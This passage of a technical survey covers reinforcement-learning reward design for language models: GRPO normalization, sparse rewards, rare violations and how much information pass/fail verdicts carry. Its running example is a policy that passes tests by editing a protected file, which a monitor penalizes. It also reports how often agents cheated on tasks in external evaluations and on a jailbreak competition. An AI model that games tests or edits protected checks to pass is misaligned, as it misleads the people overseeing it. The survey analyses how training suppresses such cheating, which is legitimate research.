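
An edit that raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points gives a gradient of +0.00196. Training now increases the number of edits, even though the penalty still applies and the monitor makes no mistakes. More rollouts would only make the estimate of that gradient more precise. The developer has to set the penalty higher than the reward gained from the violation.

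### Normalizing before or after adding

GRPO normally adds the signals and then divides by the standard deviation of the total. The alternative is to normalize each signal within the group and then add the results. In the example, the two methods can treat the same edit very differently.

In one group of eight rollouts, four pass, and one of those four edited the file. A second group has eight passes and one edit. "Separate" in the table means each signal is normalized on its own and the penalty is then multiplied by the weight shown.

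| Advantage | Pass with edit | Pass without edit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes, normalized together | 0.84 | 1.05 | −1.00 |
| Four passes, separate, weight 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.04 | −0.96 |
| Four passes, separate, weight 1 | −1.65 | 1.38 | −0.62 |
| Eight passes, normalized together | −2.65 | 0.38 | none |
| Eight passes, separate, weight 0.1 | −0.26 | 0.04 | none |

With joint normalization, training reinforces the edit in the first group and strongly discourages it in the second. When every rollout passes, only the penalty varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size, and even a penalty of 0.001 would produce the same advantage of −2.65. The monitor therefore has the most influence on prompts the policy always solves or always fails, because the task reward is constant there.

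He, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about past conversations, using groups of four rollouts. The main reward required an exact match with the reference answer and stayed at zero for several hundred steps, so only a small bonus for correct formatting, worth at most 0.2, could affect the policy. Replacing the exact match with a graded measure of word overlap solved the problem, and by step 5 the task reward averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

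Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) proposed separate normalization as a general replacement for GRPO with several rewards. Their method normalizes each reward within its group, adds the results, and rescales the total across the batch. They trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

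| | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the model lost even the little formatting it had. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The difference in scale is another likely cause, since the correctness reward could vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. Standard GRPO has the same imbalance within a group, but when all four rollouts are equally correct, the division makes differences in format count as much as differences in correctness do in other groups.

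Part of the argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout satisfies one criterion or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalizing them makes all combinations with the same weighted total indistinguishable. This is not necessarily a fault, because a developer who chooses a weighted sum has declared those combinations equally good. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a text generator for accuracy and speed, reports that normalizing the rewards separately left fewer pairs of rollouts with nearly equal advantages, but this is useful only if the added distinctions matter to the developer.

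A stronger reason to normalize signals separately is that they can cancel when added together. Suppose one answer gets 0.90 for completeness and 0.10 for brevity, and another gets 0.11 and 0.90. The totals are 1.00 and 1.01. Joint normalization turns the 0.01 difference into advantages of −1 and +1, as if the second answer were clearly better. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this amplification as a source of training instability. Separate normalization with equal weights gives both answers an advantage of zero.

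### Whether the weights mean what the developer intended

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that joint normalization multiplies each signal's weight by that signal's standard deviation and divides it by the standard deviation of the total. Across all rollouts in the coding example, weights of 1 and 0.1 become about 1 and 0.028 on the standardized signals.

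This matters most when the weights change during training, because with joint normalization, changing one weight also changes the common denominator and so the influence of every other signal. Girgis and colleagues set a limit on how often the policy may break each rule, then raise the rule's weight while violations exceed the limit and lower it otherwise. They compared the two methods on a driving benchmark, using a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images. The benchmark scores each scene from 0 to 1, with a 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. The model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning.

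| Driving score | Normalized together | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Weights adjusted during training | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Separate normalization did better than joint normalization in every row, but adjusting the weights made a larger difference. All four versions with fixed weights drove worse than the model they started from. Both choices mattered on school mathematics problems, where brevity was the main reward and correctness was one of the rules. With adjusted weights, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.7% accuracy under separate normalization and 73.1% under joint normalization. GDPO, which also normalizes separately but keeps its weights fixed, reached 76.8%.

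Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) recommend the opposite in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. They prove that normalizing signals separately divides each signal's weight by its standard deviation, which changes as the policy changes. If the standard deviations all differ, the intended balance is preserved only when a single objective has all the weight. They tested a hybrid truck controller that balances six costs, including fuel and emissions, and must end each trip with the battery close to 55% charged. When they normalized before weighting, the battery finished up to 0.3 percentage points above the permitted range, and the controller hardly responded to changes in the weights. This comparison used one training run per variant and no language model.

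The two proofs are compatible because their weights are in different units. Joint normalization preserves the ratio between points of reward, so within a group the penalty for an edit is always a tenth of the reward for a pass. Separate normalization preserves the ratio between standard deviations. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty for an edit is 0.15 of the reward for a pass in the group with four passes, and it would be 0.10 if only one of the eight rollouts had passed. A developer who wants a specific ratio, such as how much a violation counts relative to a completed task, should add the rewards before normalizing. Separate normalization suits arbitrary scales, such as ratings from two unrelated judges, but the developer then no longer controls the ratio.

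Neither method guarantees that changing a weight changes behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only reducing it to 0.25 clearly made the model follow the limit less closely. Staying short was so much easier than being correct that the model learned it almost completely at the three higher weights.

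Giving the length reward only for correct answers had more effect than changing its weight. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The condition removes the reward for short, wrong answers, which no choice of weight can do.

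### A signal used in few conversations

A signal that applies in only 2% of training episodes contributes 2% of the average gradient it would contribute if it applied in all of them. This contribution is small in any one update, but if its direction is consistent, its total grows in proportion to the number of updates, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. All episodes share the same parameters, so the signal may also affect behavior in the other 98%.

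OpenAI found such a case while investigating why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures over answers to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

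The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt, though the absolute increase was smaller because they started from a lower level. OpenAI gives the 2.5% as a share of ChatGPT's responses and does not report the share of training episodes, so we can't tell from this case how rarely a signal can apply and still spread.

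The creature mentions also spread through supervised training. OpenAI found many of them in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, a later model, and describes a loop in which rollouts from one stage of training become examples for the next. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. To stop the habit, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

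## Sparse signals: rare successes and rare violations

A verdict that perfectly separates good behaviour from bad can still have almost no effect on training if one of the two outcomes hardly ever occurs. For example, a weak model rarely solves an olympiad problem, and a well-behaved agent rarely edits a protected file, so nearly all rollouts for a prompt get the same reward.

### Groups without contrast

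Suppose each rollout for a prompt succeeds independently with probability p. All G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all succeed with probability p^G. In every other case the group is mixed, so

P(mixed group) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | about 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
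| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* and note that it is close to Gp when successes are rare. They call the missing signal a finite-sample problem, because the average reward can have a nonzero gradient even when the estimate is zero. For the one-logit policy, however, the true gradient is also small. A group of eight with one success gives a leave-one-out estimate of 0.125. At p = 0.001, such groups occur 0.8% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.001, which equals the true gradient. That average includes the zeros from all-fail groups, and even with the exact gradient, a developer would take tiny steps.

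GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, calculates that when the success probability p is small, GRPO's weight on a prompt shrinks as √p, while the plain gradient's weight shrinks as p. At p = 0.01, the two weights are about 0.10 and 0.01. This calculation assumes unlimited rollouts. In groups of eight rollouts, most of which contain no success at p = 0.01, GRPO's average weight is only about 0.026.

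In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups lack contrast when training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. They used groups of four responses. During training, 83% of responses got a reward of zero, and 74% of groups had no contrast. If every response had had the same 17% chance of success, only about 47% of groups would have lacked contrast. The successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks or stages of training, so an average success rate can greatly overstate how many groups are useful.

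Some prompts never produce a success. Liao and colleagues trained a policy on 64,000 mathematics prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and even after long training it had never answered many of them correctly. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,500 such prompts with 32 rollouts each. Accuracy on other benchmarks rose slightly and later fell, which they attribute to overfitting on the few prompts the model could solve.

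### Rare-event simulation and importance sampling

Engineers have the same difficulty when they simulate a network to estimate how often a data buffer overflows. If an event has probability p, the number of events in n simulations has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The relative error of the estimated probability is therefore

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The one-logit policy's gradient estimate without a baseline has the same relative error. A 10% error again requires about 100 events, which takes 100,000 simulations at p = 0.001.

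Importance sampling reduces the error by simulating a different system in which the event is common. The engineer draws each sample y from a distribution g instead of π and multiplies the result by the weight π(y)/g(y):

Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ g(y) [π(y)/g(y)] f(y)

The two sums are equal as long as g can produce every outcome for which π(y) f(y) is not zero. Suppose an acceptable answer has probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under g. Each acceptable answer then gets a weight of 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but estimating it with a 10% error now takes 100 samples instead of 100,000.

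Choosing g is the hard part. If g rarely produces one kind of success that π does produce, most batches give an estimate that is too low and a few give one that is far too high. Long texts make this worse because the weight is the product of the per-token ratios. A ratio of 0.95 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 0.00004.

Even a perfect g only makes the gradient estimate more precise. The gradient itself is still 0.001 because the weights cancel the extra successes. To make the model learn faster, the developer has to omit the weights, which changes the objective. The update then raises the probability of every success that g finds, much as supervised training on those answers would.

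### Answers the base model almost never gives

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove how many verdicts this kind of training needs. They study a simplified language model with fixed features, and training changes only the final linear layer. Each prompt has one correct response, and the verdict is 1 only if the whole response matches it. The margin γ measures how clearly the best parameters separate each correct token from the alternatives.

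On prompts where the base model gives the correct response with probability at least α, a variant of policy gradient reduces the error to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

verdicts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The term 1/α is the average number of attempts before the first success. For a target error of 5%, lowering α from 1% to 0.01% raises the sum in brackets from 120 to 10,020.

In this variant, the current policy attempts each prompt once. If it fails, the algorithm draws further attempts, using the base model half the time and uniformly random tokens the other half, until one succeeds or a limit is reached. It trains on the success without an importance weight. The procedure therefore searches for a success and then imitates it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no learner with the same base model and the same kind of verdict needs substantially fewer verdicts.

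When the base model does no better than random guessing on a prompt, the correct response is said to lie outside the model's support. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a response of L tokens, a random guess is right with probability V^(−L), so the number of verdicts needed can grow exponentially with length. If the base model is at this level on 10% of prompts, reducing the overall error below 10% can take on the order of V^L verdicts, which is the number of possible responses. A verdict after every token would reduce this to the order of V × L.

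These lower bounds describe the worst case. Real prompts often have many correct responses, and training on solvable prompts can make related ones solvable too. The theorem shows only that a developer cannot rely on this. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training made correct answers more likely on most problems, but on the hardest ones both models had an estimated success rate of zero. This result is consistent with the barrier but does not prove it, because a finite sample cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one.

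### Good answers that become rarer during training

The 1/α bound depends on drawing attempts from the base model throughout training. Ordinary policy-gradient training draws them from the current policy, so a good answer must stay reasonably likely as the policy changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the probability of a good answer can collapse while the average reward keeps rising.

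In an example coding task, one clean fix passes the tests and earns a reward of 1. One shortcut also passes but edits a protected file, so a monitor deducts 0.1 and it earns 0.9. Thousands of other programs fail and earn 0. The base model writes the clean fix with probability 1/6 and the shortcut with probability 1/2, with the remaining 1/3 spread thinly over the failing programs. Each program has its own logit.

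The exact gradient for a logit is the program's probability times its advantage. With an average reward of 0.617, this is 0.064 for the clean fix and 0.142 for the shortcut. Both logits rise, but a program gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate, which is 0.081. The clean fix therefore becomes less likely, although it has the highest reward. By the time the average reward reaches 0.8, its probability has fallen from 17% to 10% and is still falling. This happens because the shortcut starts out more common, not because of sampling noise or monitor errors, which are both absent here.

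Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of attempts needed to get an optimal answer. In their construction, that number starts at no more than 6 and grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the remaining gap in average reward. The number of gradient steps grows at least as fast. Drawing several answers from the base model and keeping the best would avoid the problem. In the coding task, ten draws include the clean fix 84% of the time.

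A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has no gradient at the start, when the policy equals the base model, and it must be weak for the policy to improve much. The best policy under the penalty writes the clean fix at least nine times as often as the shortcut only if the penalty's weight λ is at most 0.03.

Huang and colleagues solve this by keeping the penalty strong but repeatedly resetting its reference to the latest policy. The target for each round is then the latest policy's probabilities, multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and rescaled to sum to one. With λ = 1, one exact round raises the clean fix from 17% to 22%, and after 33 rounds it is nine times as likely as the shortcut. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets, they prove that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially in 1/ε and the base model's coverage. The proof assumes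 that the policy and the reward are built on the same fixed features.

The collapse in this example can happen only if the reward has intermediate values. With yes-or-no rewards on a single prompt and no KL penalty, the average reward is the probability of an optimal answer, so small steps along the exact gradient cannot lower that probability. With many prompts, the average can rise while success on a hard prompt falls.

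### How rare violations decline

A violation that training has already made uncommon is sparse in the same mathematical sense, but it behaves differently over time. Suppose the policy commits a violation with probability q and receives a reward of −1 when it does. The gradient for the violation's log-odds is −q(1 − q). With a learning rate η, the log-odds fall at the rate ηq(1 − q), and q changes by q(1 − q) for each unit of change in the log-odds. For small q, this gives

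dq/dt = −ηq²(1 − q)² ≈ −ηq²

The solution is 1/q(t) = 1/q(0) + ηt. Reducing the rate q from 1% to 0.1% takes 900/η time units, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes another 9,000/η. These times assume the exact gradient, so they include no delay from noise.

The rate of a rare success follows the same equation with the sign reversed. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% takes about 900/η, but going from 1% to 50% takes about 108/η, because each gain makes the next success more frequent. Suppressing a violation slows as it proceeds, because each reduction leaves fewer violations to train on.

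With n rollouts per update, the expected number of violations seen while the violation rate q falls tenfold is about 2.3n/η, regardless of the starting rate. For n = 1,000 and η = 1, that is about 2,300 violations. Reducing q from 1% to 0.1% takes 900,000 rollouts, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes 9 million. At q = 0.01%, only about 10% of batches of 1,000 rollouts contain any violation.

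In the other 90% of batches, nothing counteracts side effects from the rest of training. If other rewards raise the violation's log-odds by an average of δ per update, the violation rate q stops falling at δ/η. With η = 1, an average increase of 0.0001 per update is enough to hold the rate at 0.01%.

The one-logit calculation also treats all violations as one behaviour. If a 1% rate consisted of 100 unrelated violations, each with its own logit and a probability of 0.01%, halving the total rate would take 10,000/η instead of 100/η. A real model falls between these two cases, because a penalty for one kind of violation usually affects similar ones.

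Recent tests give an idea of realistic values of q. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the tracker's figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last column below applies the mixed-group formula to each rate.

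| Model | Runs with cheating | Mixed groups if G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% |

These rates come from tests of finished models, so they do not measure how often the models cheated during training. Each rate is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model with an average of 0.8% might cheat in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others, which would give training a strong signal in that scenario and none in the rest.

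Under the one-logit equation, the starting rate of cheating hardly affects how long it takes to make cheating very rare. Reaching 0.01% takes about 10,020/η from 62.8% and 9,880/η from 0.8%, because nearly all of the time is spent below 0.8%.

Such low rates are also hard to measure with tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 475 tests per model and found that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them. A model that cheated 0.1% of the time would have a 62% chance of not cheating in any of the 475.

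### Remedies that use the same outcomes differently

Larger groups more often contain both successes and failures, but they do not make successes more frequent. On average, a group of 64 rollouts contains as many successes as eight groups of eight. With a leave-one-out baseline, both give the same expected gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a lone success an advantage of 7.9 in a group of 64 and 2.6 in a group of eight, so larger groups shift weight toward hard prompts.

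Filtering discards groups whose verdicts are all the same and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This avoids computing useless updates, but the discarded groups still need verdicts. At p = 0.01, a developer needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 verdicts, to get one mixed group. Filtering mainly makes each update larger. It keeps the same balance between prompts in the average update, as with the mixed groups that Yang and colleagues studied, although Liao and colleagues warn that it biases training toward easier prompts. With filtering, the probability q of a rare violation falls by a roughly constant factor per update, while the number of rollouts needed to fill each batch grows as 1/q.

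A developer can also change how much each rollout counts. When successes are rare, most rollouts in a mixed group have negative advantages. *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of those rollouts so that many failures do not dominate the update. That reasoning is incomplete because advantages within a group sum to zero. In a group of eight with one success, the seven failures together carry only as much weight as the success. Reducing the weight of failures is the same as lowering the baseline and rescaling the group, which makes the policy commit faster to what it has just tried, as Chung and colleagues found for low baselines.

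Sana and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to diagnose faults in 5G networks and got better results by reducing the weight on failures than by counting them fully or ignoring them. The final reward was 0.83 with a weight of 0.6, compared with 0.72 at full weight and 0.71 when failures were ignored. A rule that set the weight automatically from the share of positive advantages reached 0.84. When training ignored failures, answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens, compared with 653 at a weight of 0.6, so the policy had apparently learned to guess.

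Kaddour's method, Target Policy Optimization, computes a target probability for each rollout in the group and trains the policy to match it. In an exact calculation with ten possible answers, its weight at p = 0.1 is 0.73, compared with 0.33 for GRPO. Kaddour tested it on small transformers that had to reverse a sequence of ten binary tokens and got a reward only if the whole output was right. Its error rate was 7.4%, compared with 50.4% for GRPO. A random policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so about half of the batches of 800 rollouts contain a success even at the start. If a group has no success, the target equals the old policy, so the method learns nothing from it.

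### Remedies that make the rare outcome more common

Hints raise p directly. In Liao and colleagues' method, when every rollout for a prompt fails, the policy reads a reference solution, writes a short plan from it, and tries again with the plan added to the prompt and the same verifier. If the hint raises p from 0.001 to 0.3, the share of mixed groups rises from 0.8% to 94%. Hints that raise p close to 1 make mixed groups rare again, so the best hints lead to success about half the time.

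The update raises the probability of correct answers given the hint, so improvement for users depends on the model carrying over what it learned to prompts without a hint. Across six benchmarks, the method scored 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points higher than GRPO, depending on the model. Liao and colleagues describe an alternative that samples with the hint but leaves it out when computing the log-probability. This amounts to importance sampling without the weights, and it was markedly less stable.

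*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines a curriculum, which changes the prompts the policy sees, with demonstrations, which change the policy itself. The method sorts mathematics problems by how many attempts the policy needs to first succeed, up to a limit of 256. A stronger model writes solutions for 20 problems at the edge of the policy's ability, and the policy trains on those solutions before GRPO continues on problems of suitable difficulty. The cycle is repeated three times. Across five models, the method raised the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

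Cai and colleagues interpret the gain as reasoning beyond the base model's capacity. However, raising the success rate p from 0.01% to 1% would by itself raise the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 2.5% to 92%, so some of the new successes may have been possible before but very rare. The distinction matters little for training, because a policy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts learns almost nothing from ordinary groups of rollouts.

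In long agent tasks, each failed attempt uses far more computation. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) trains agents on software repairs that took one of its models an average of 84 turns. When every rollout in a group fails, a stronger 122-billion-parameter model picks a point in one of them and writes three short corrections. The policy then attempts the rest of the task three times from each correction and is trained to imitate the corrections that led to a success. Groups with mixed outcomes go through GRPO as usual. The table compares this method with full demonstrations by the same stronger model.

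| Tasks solved (%) | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| Demonstrations | 21.5 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |
| Short corrections with GRPO | 25.7 | 29.3 | 61.2 | 50.7 |

On software tasks, demonstrations improved the weaker model about twice as much as GRPO did. The stronger model, which already solved half of the tasks, gained slightly more from GRPO. This fits the theory that models learn slowly from verdicts alone when success is rare. Of the software tasks that the policy initially failed, it solved 8.1% with GRPO alone and 18.9% with GRPO plus short corrections.

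The equivalent remedy for violations is to search for situations in which the policy misbehaves. If a violation occurs in 0.01% of ordinary rollouts but in 20% of rollouts for a prompt that a tester has found, the gradient for that prompt is 1,600 times larger, and 83% of groups of eight rollouts contain both violating and compliant ones. Weighting the prompt by how often it occurs in ordinary use would remove most of that advantage, so the developer has to train on an unrepresentative set of prompts.

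Such searches can produce many examples. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at all. The competition tested finished models, but developers could use the same kind of search to find prompts for training. How much training on these prompts lowers the violation rate in ordinary use depends on whether the violations testers find resemble those they miss, because a violation with its own logit and a probability of 0.01% becomes less likely only when it is sampled, which happens about once in 10,000 samples.

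## Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

A pass-or-fail verdict reduces everything a judge noticed about a rollout to at most one bit. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the entropy of the verdict measures how much information it carries on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no verdict carries an average of 1 bit when the probability of success, p, is 0.5. The average falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is unlikely, but it happens on average once in a hundred attempts. Each failure carries only 0.014 bits.

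### What the entropy limits

The current policy generates the rollout without access to the verdict, so the rollout alone adds no information about the judge's standards. An update computed from the rollout and the verdict therefore cannot contain more information about those standards than the verdict does. The gradient has billions of entries, but the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) explains that multiplying a long vector by one number adds no information about the goal. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) measured how the rollouts in a group contribute to the gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model. The contributions lay mostly along about two directions, even in groups of eight rollouts.

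Entropy does not measure how useful an update is. A judge who flips a coin produces one bit per verdict, but the policy learns nothing from the verdicts. A reward that is either 0.98 or 1 carries as many bits as one that is either 0 or 1, but its gradient is 50 times smaller.

Policy gradients can also waste most of the information in a verdict. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on questions about personnel records. Some questions asked for a secret two-digit code that appeared only in the target answer. A random code holds 6.6 bits, and one passing verdict identifies it. GRPO sampled 1,536 answers for each of the most frequent codes, and between 0 and 10 per code were right. Even the code that the policy guessed correctly ten times became only about 1.4 times as likely as before. Supervised training on the same data stored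 92% of the bits in the codes.

The result differed for three-digit addition, where the model already gave the right answer in most samples. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy, but GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 for supervised training. A rewarded rollout contains the whole answer, so the model can store that answer after repeated rewards even though each verdict is a single bit. Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the policy rarely produces.

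### How few parameters are enough

If verdicts carry so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be able to hold it. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in 2025 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. The width of these two matrices is called the rank and can be as small as 1.

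Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information yes-or-no verdicts provide in a training run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each. At one bit per sample, the total is at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 3 million parameters, and earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would be about 6 million bits for this adapter. Rank-1 adapters matched full training on two sets of mathematics problems when each method used its best learning rate. But in supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

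*sft v rl* considers questions with exactly one right answer. At most one of K different sampled answers can be right, so there are K + 1 possible outcomes and the verdicts carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits per question. For 32 samples this is about 5 bits instead of 32, which lowers the total from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The lower count doesn't apply to tasks such as programming, where many different answers can be right. The adapter can store more than either total.

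Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* with TinyLoRA, a method that adjusts the model along fixed random directions and trains only how far to move along each. With 13 trained parameters, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised training with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Part of the rise from 76% may reflect prompting or answer format, because Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the same untrained model scored 88.2%. On harder problems, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the average improvement that full training gave across six benchmarks.

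The 13 parameters occupy 208 bits, while the training run used about 90,000 verdicts. The model therefore kept at most 0.2% of the information the verdicts could have carried, so the small number of bits in each verdict cannot explain why so few parameters were enough. More likely, the base model needed only a small adjustment. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also supports this explanation. It trained rank-32 adapters to imitate the output probabilities of models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Imitation provides far more information than verdicts, yet these small adapters, trained on 100 problems, matched the accuracy of the models they copied.

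Morris and colleagues argue that the few bits in a verdict are valuable because they concern the goal. Features of a rollout that affect the verdict are correlated with the reward, so their influence accumulates over fresh samples, while the influence of irrelevant features cancels out. A demonstration does not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so a supervised model has to store the wording along with the method. But the comparison does not isolate this effect, because the supervised model learned from answers it had not written. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training it on its own outputs might change the result.

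Higher-rank adapters allow larger changes to the policy. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), rank-256 adapters changed the policy's entropy up to three times as much as rank-8 adapters. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama model drifted without producing better answers, so larger changes were not always improvements.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

For yes-or-no rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes which prompts receive the most weight. Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update is exactly

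update = σ × (mean score of passing rollouts − mean score of failing rollouts)

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

As before, "scores" here means gradients of log-probability. Without the division by σ, the factor is σ² instead of σ. In the date-sorting example, where three of eight programs passed, the factor is 0.48 with the division and 0.23 without it.

For the one-logit policy, the difference between the mean scores is always 1. In large groups, the expected update on the logit is therefore √(p(1 − p)) with the division, compared with p(1 − p) for the plain gradient. The difference is much smaller in groups of eight:

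| Success rate p | Plain gradient | Divided, very large groups | Divided, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 |

A prompt with p = 0.5 gets 25 times the update of one with p = 0.01 under the plain gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this ratio to 5 in very large groups, but only to 18 in groups of eight. The reduction is smaller in small groups because few of them contain both successes and failures at p = 0.01, and a lone success among eight has an advantage of 2.6 instead of the 9.9 that the true standard deviation would give. Yang and colleagues prove that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to extremely hard prompts in this way, even after normalization.

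Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on real problems using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In very large groups, dividing by σ would raise the share of the total gradient from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight and a policy with a separate logit for each prompt, the share was 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it. The hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Part of that lead may come from larger steps, because σ never exceeds one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every update.

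The extra weight on very easy prompts matters for rules that the policy already follows almost always. When violations are much rarer than one in G rollouts, the division makes training suppress them about √(G − 1) times as fast. With groups of eight, reducing a violation rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 340/η time units instead of 900/η, where η is the learning rate. Even with the division, the next tenfold reduction still takes ten times as long.

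### Different functions of the success rate

The division changes the balance between prompts, so it also changes what training maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms for yes-or-no rewards maximize the average over prompts of h(p), where p is the success rate on a prompt and h is some increasing function.

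Their proof covers any method in which a rollout's weight depends only on its own verdict and on the number of successes among the group's other rollouts. Averaging over that number leaves the gradient of p multiplied by a function of p. That multiplier is the slope of h, so integrating it gives the objective. In very large groups, the results are:

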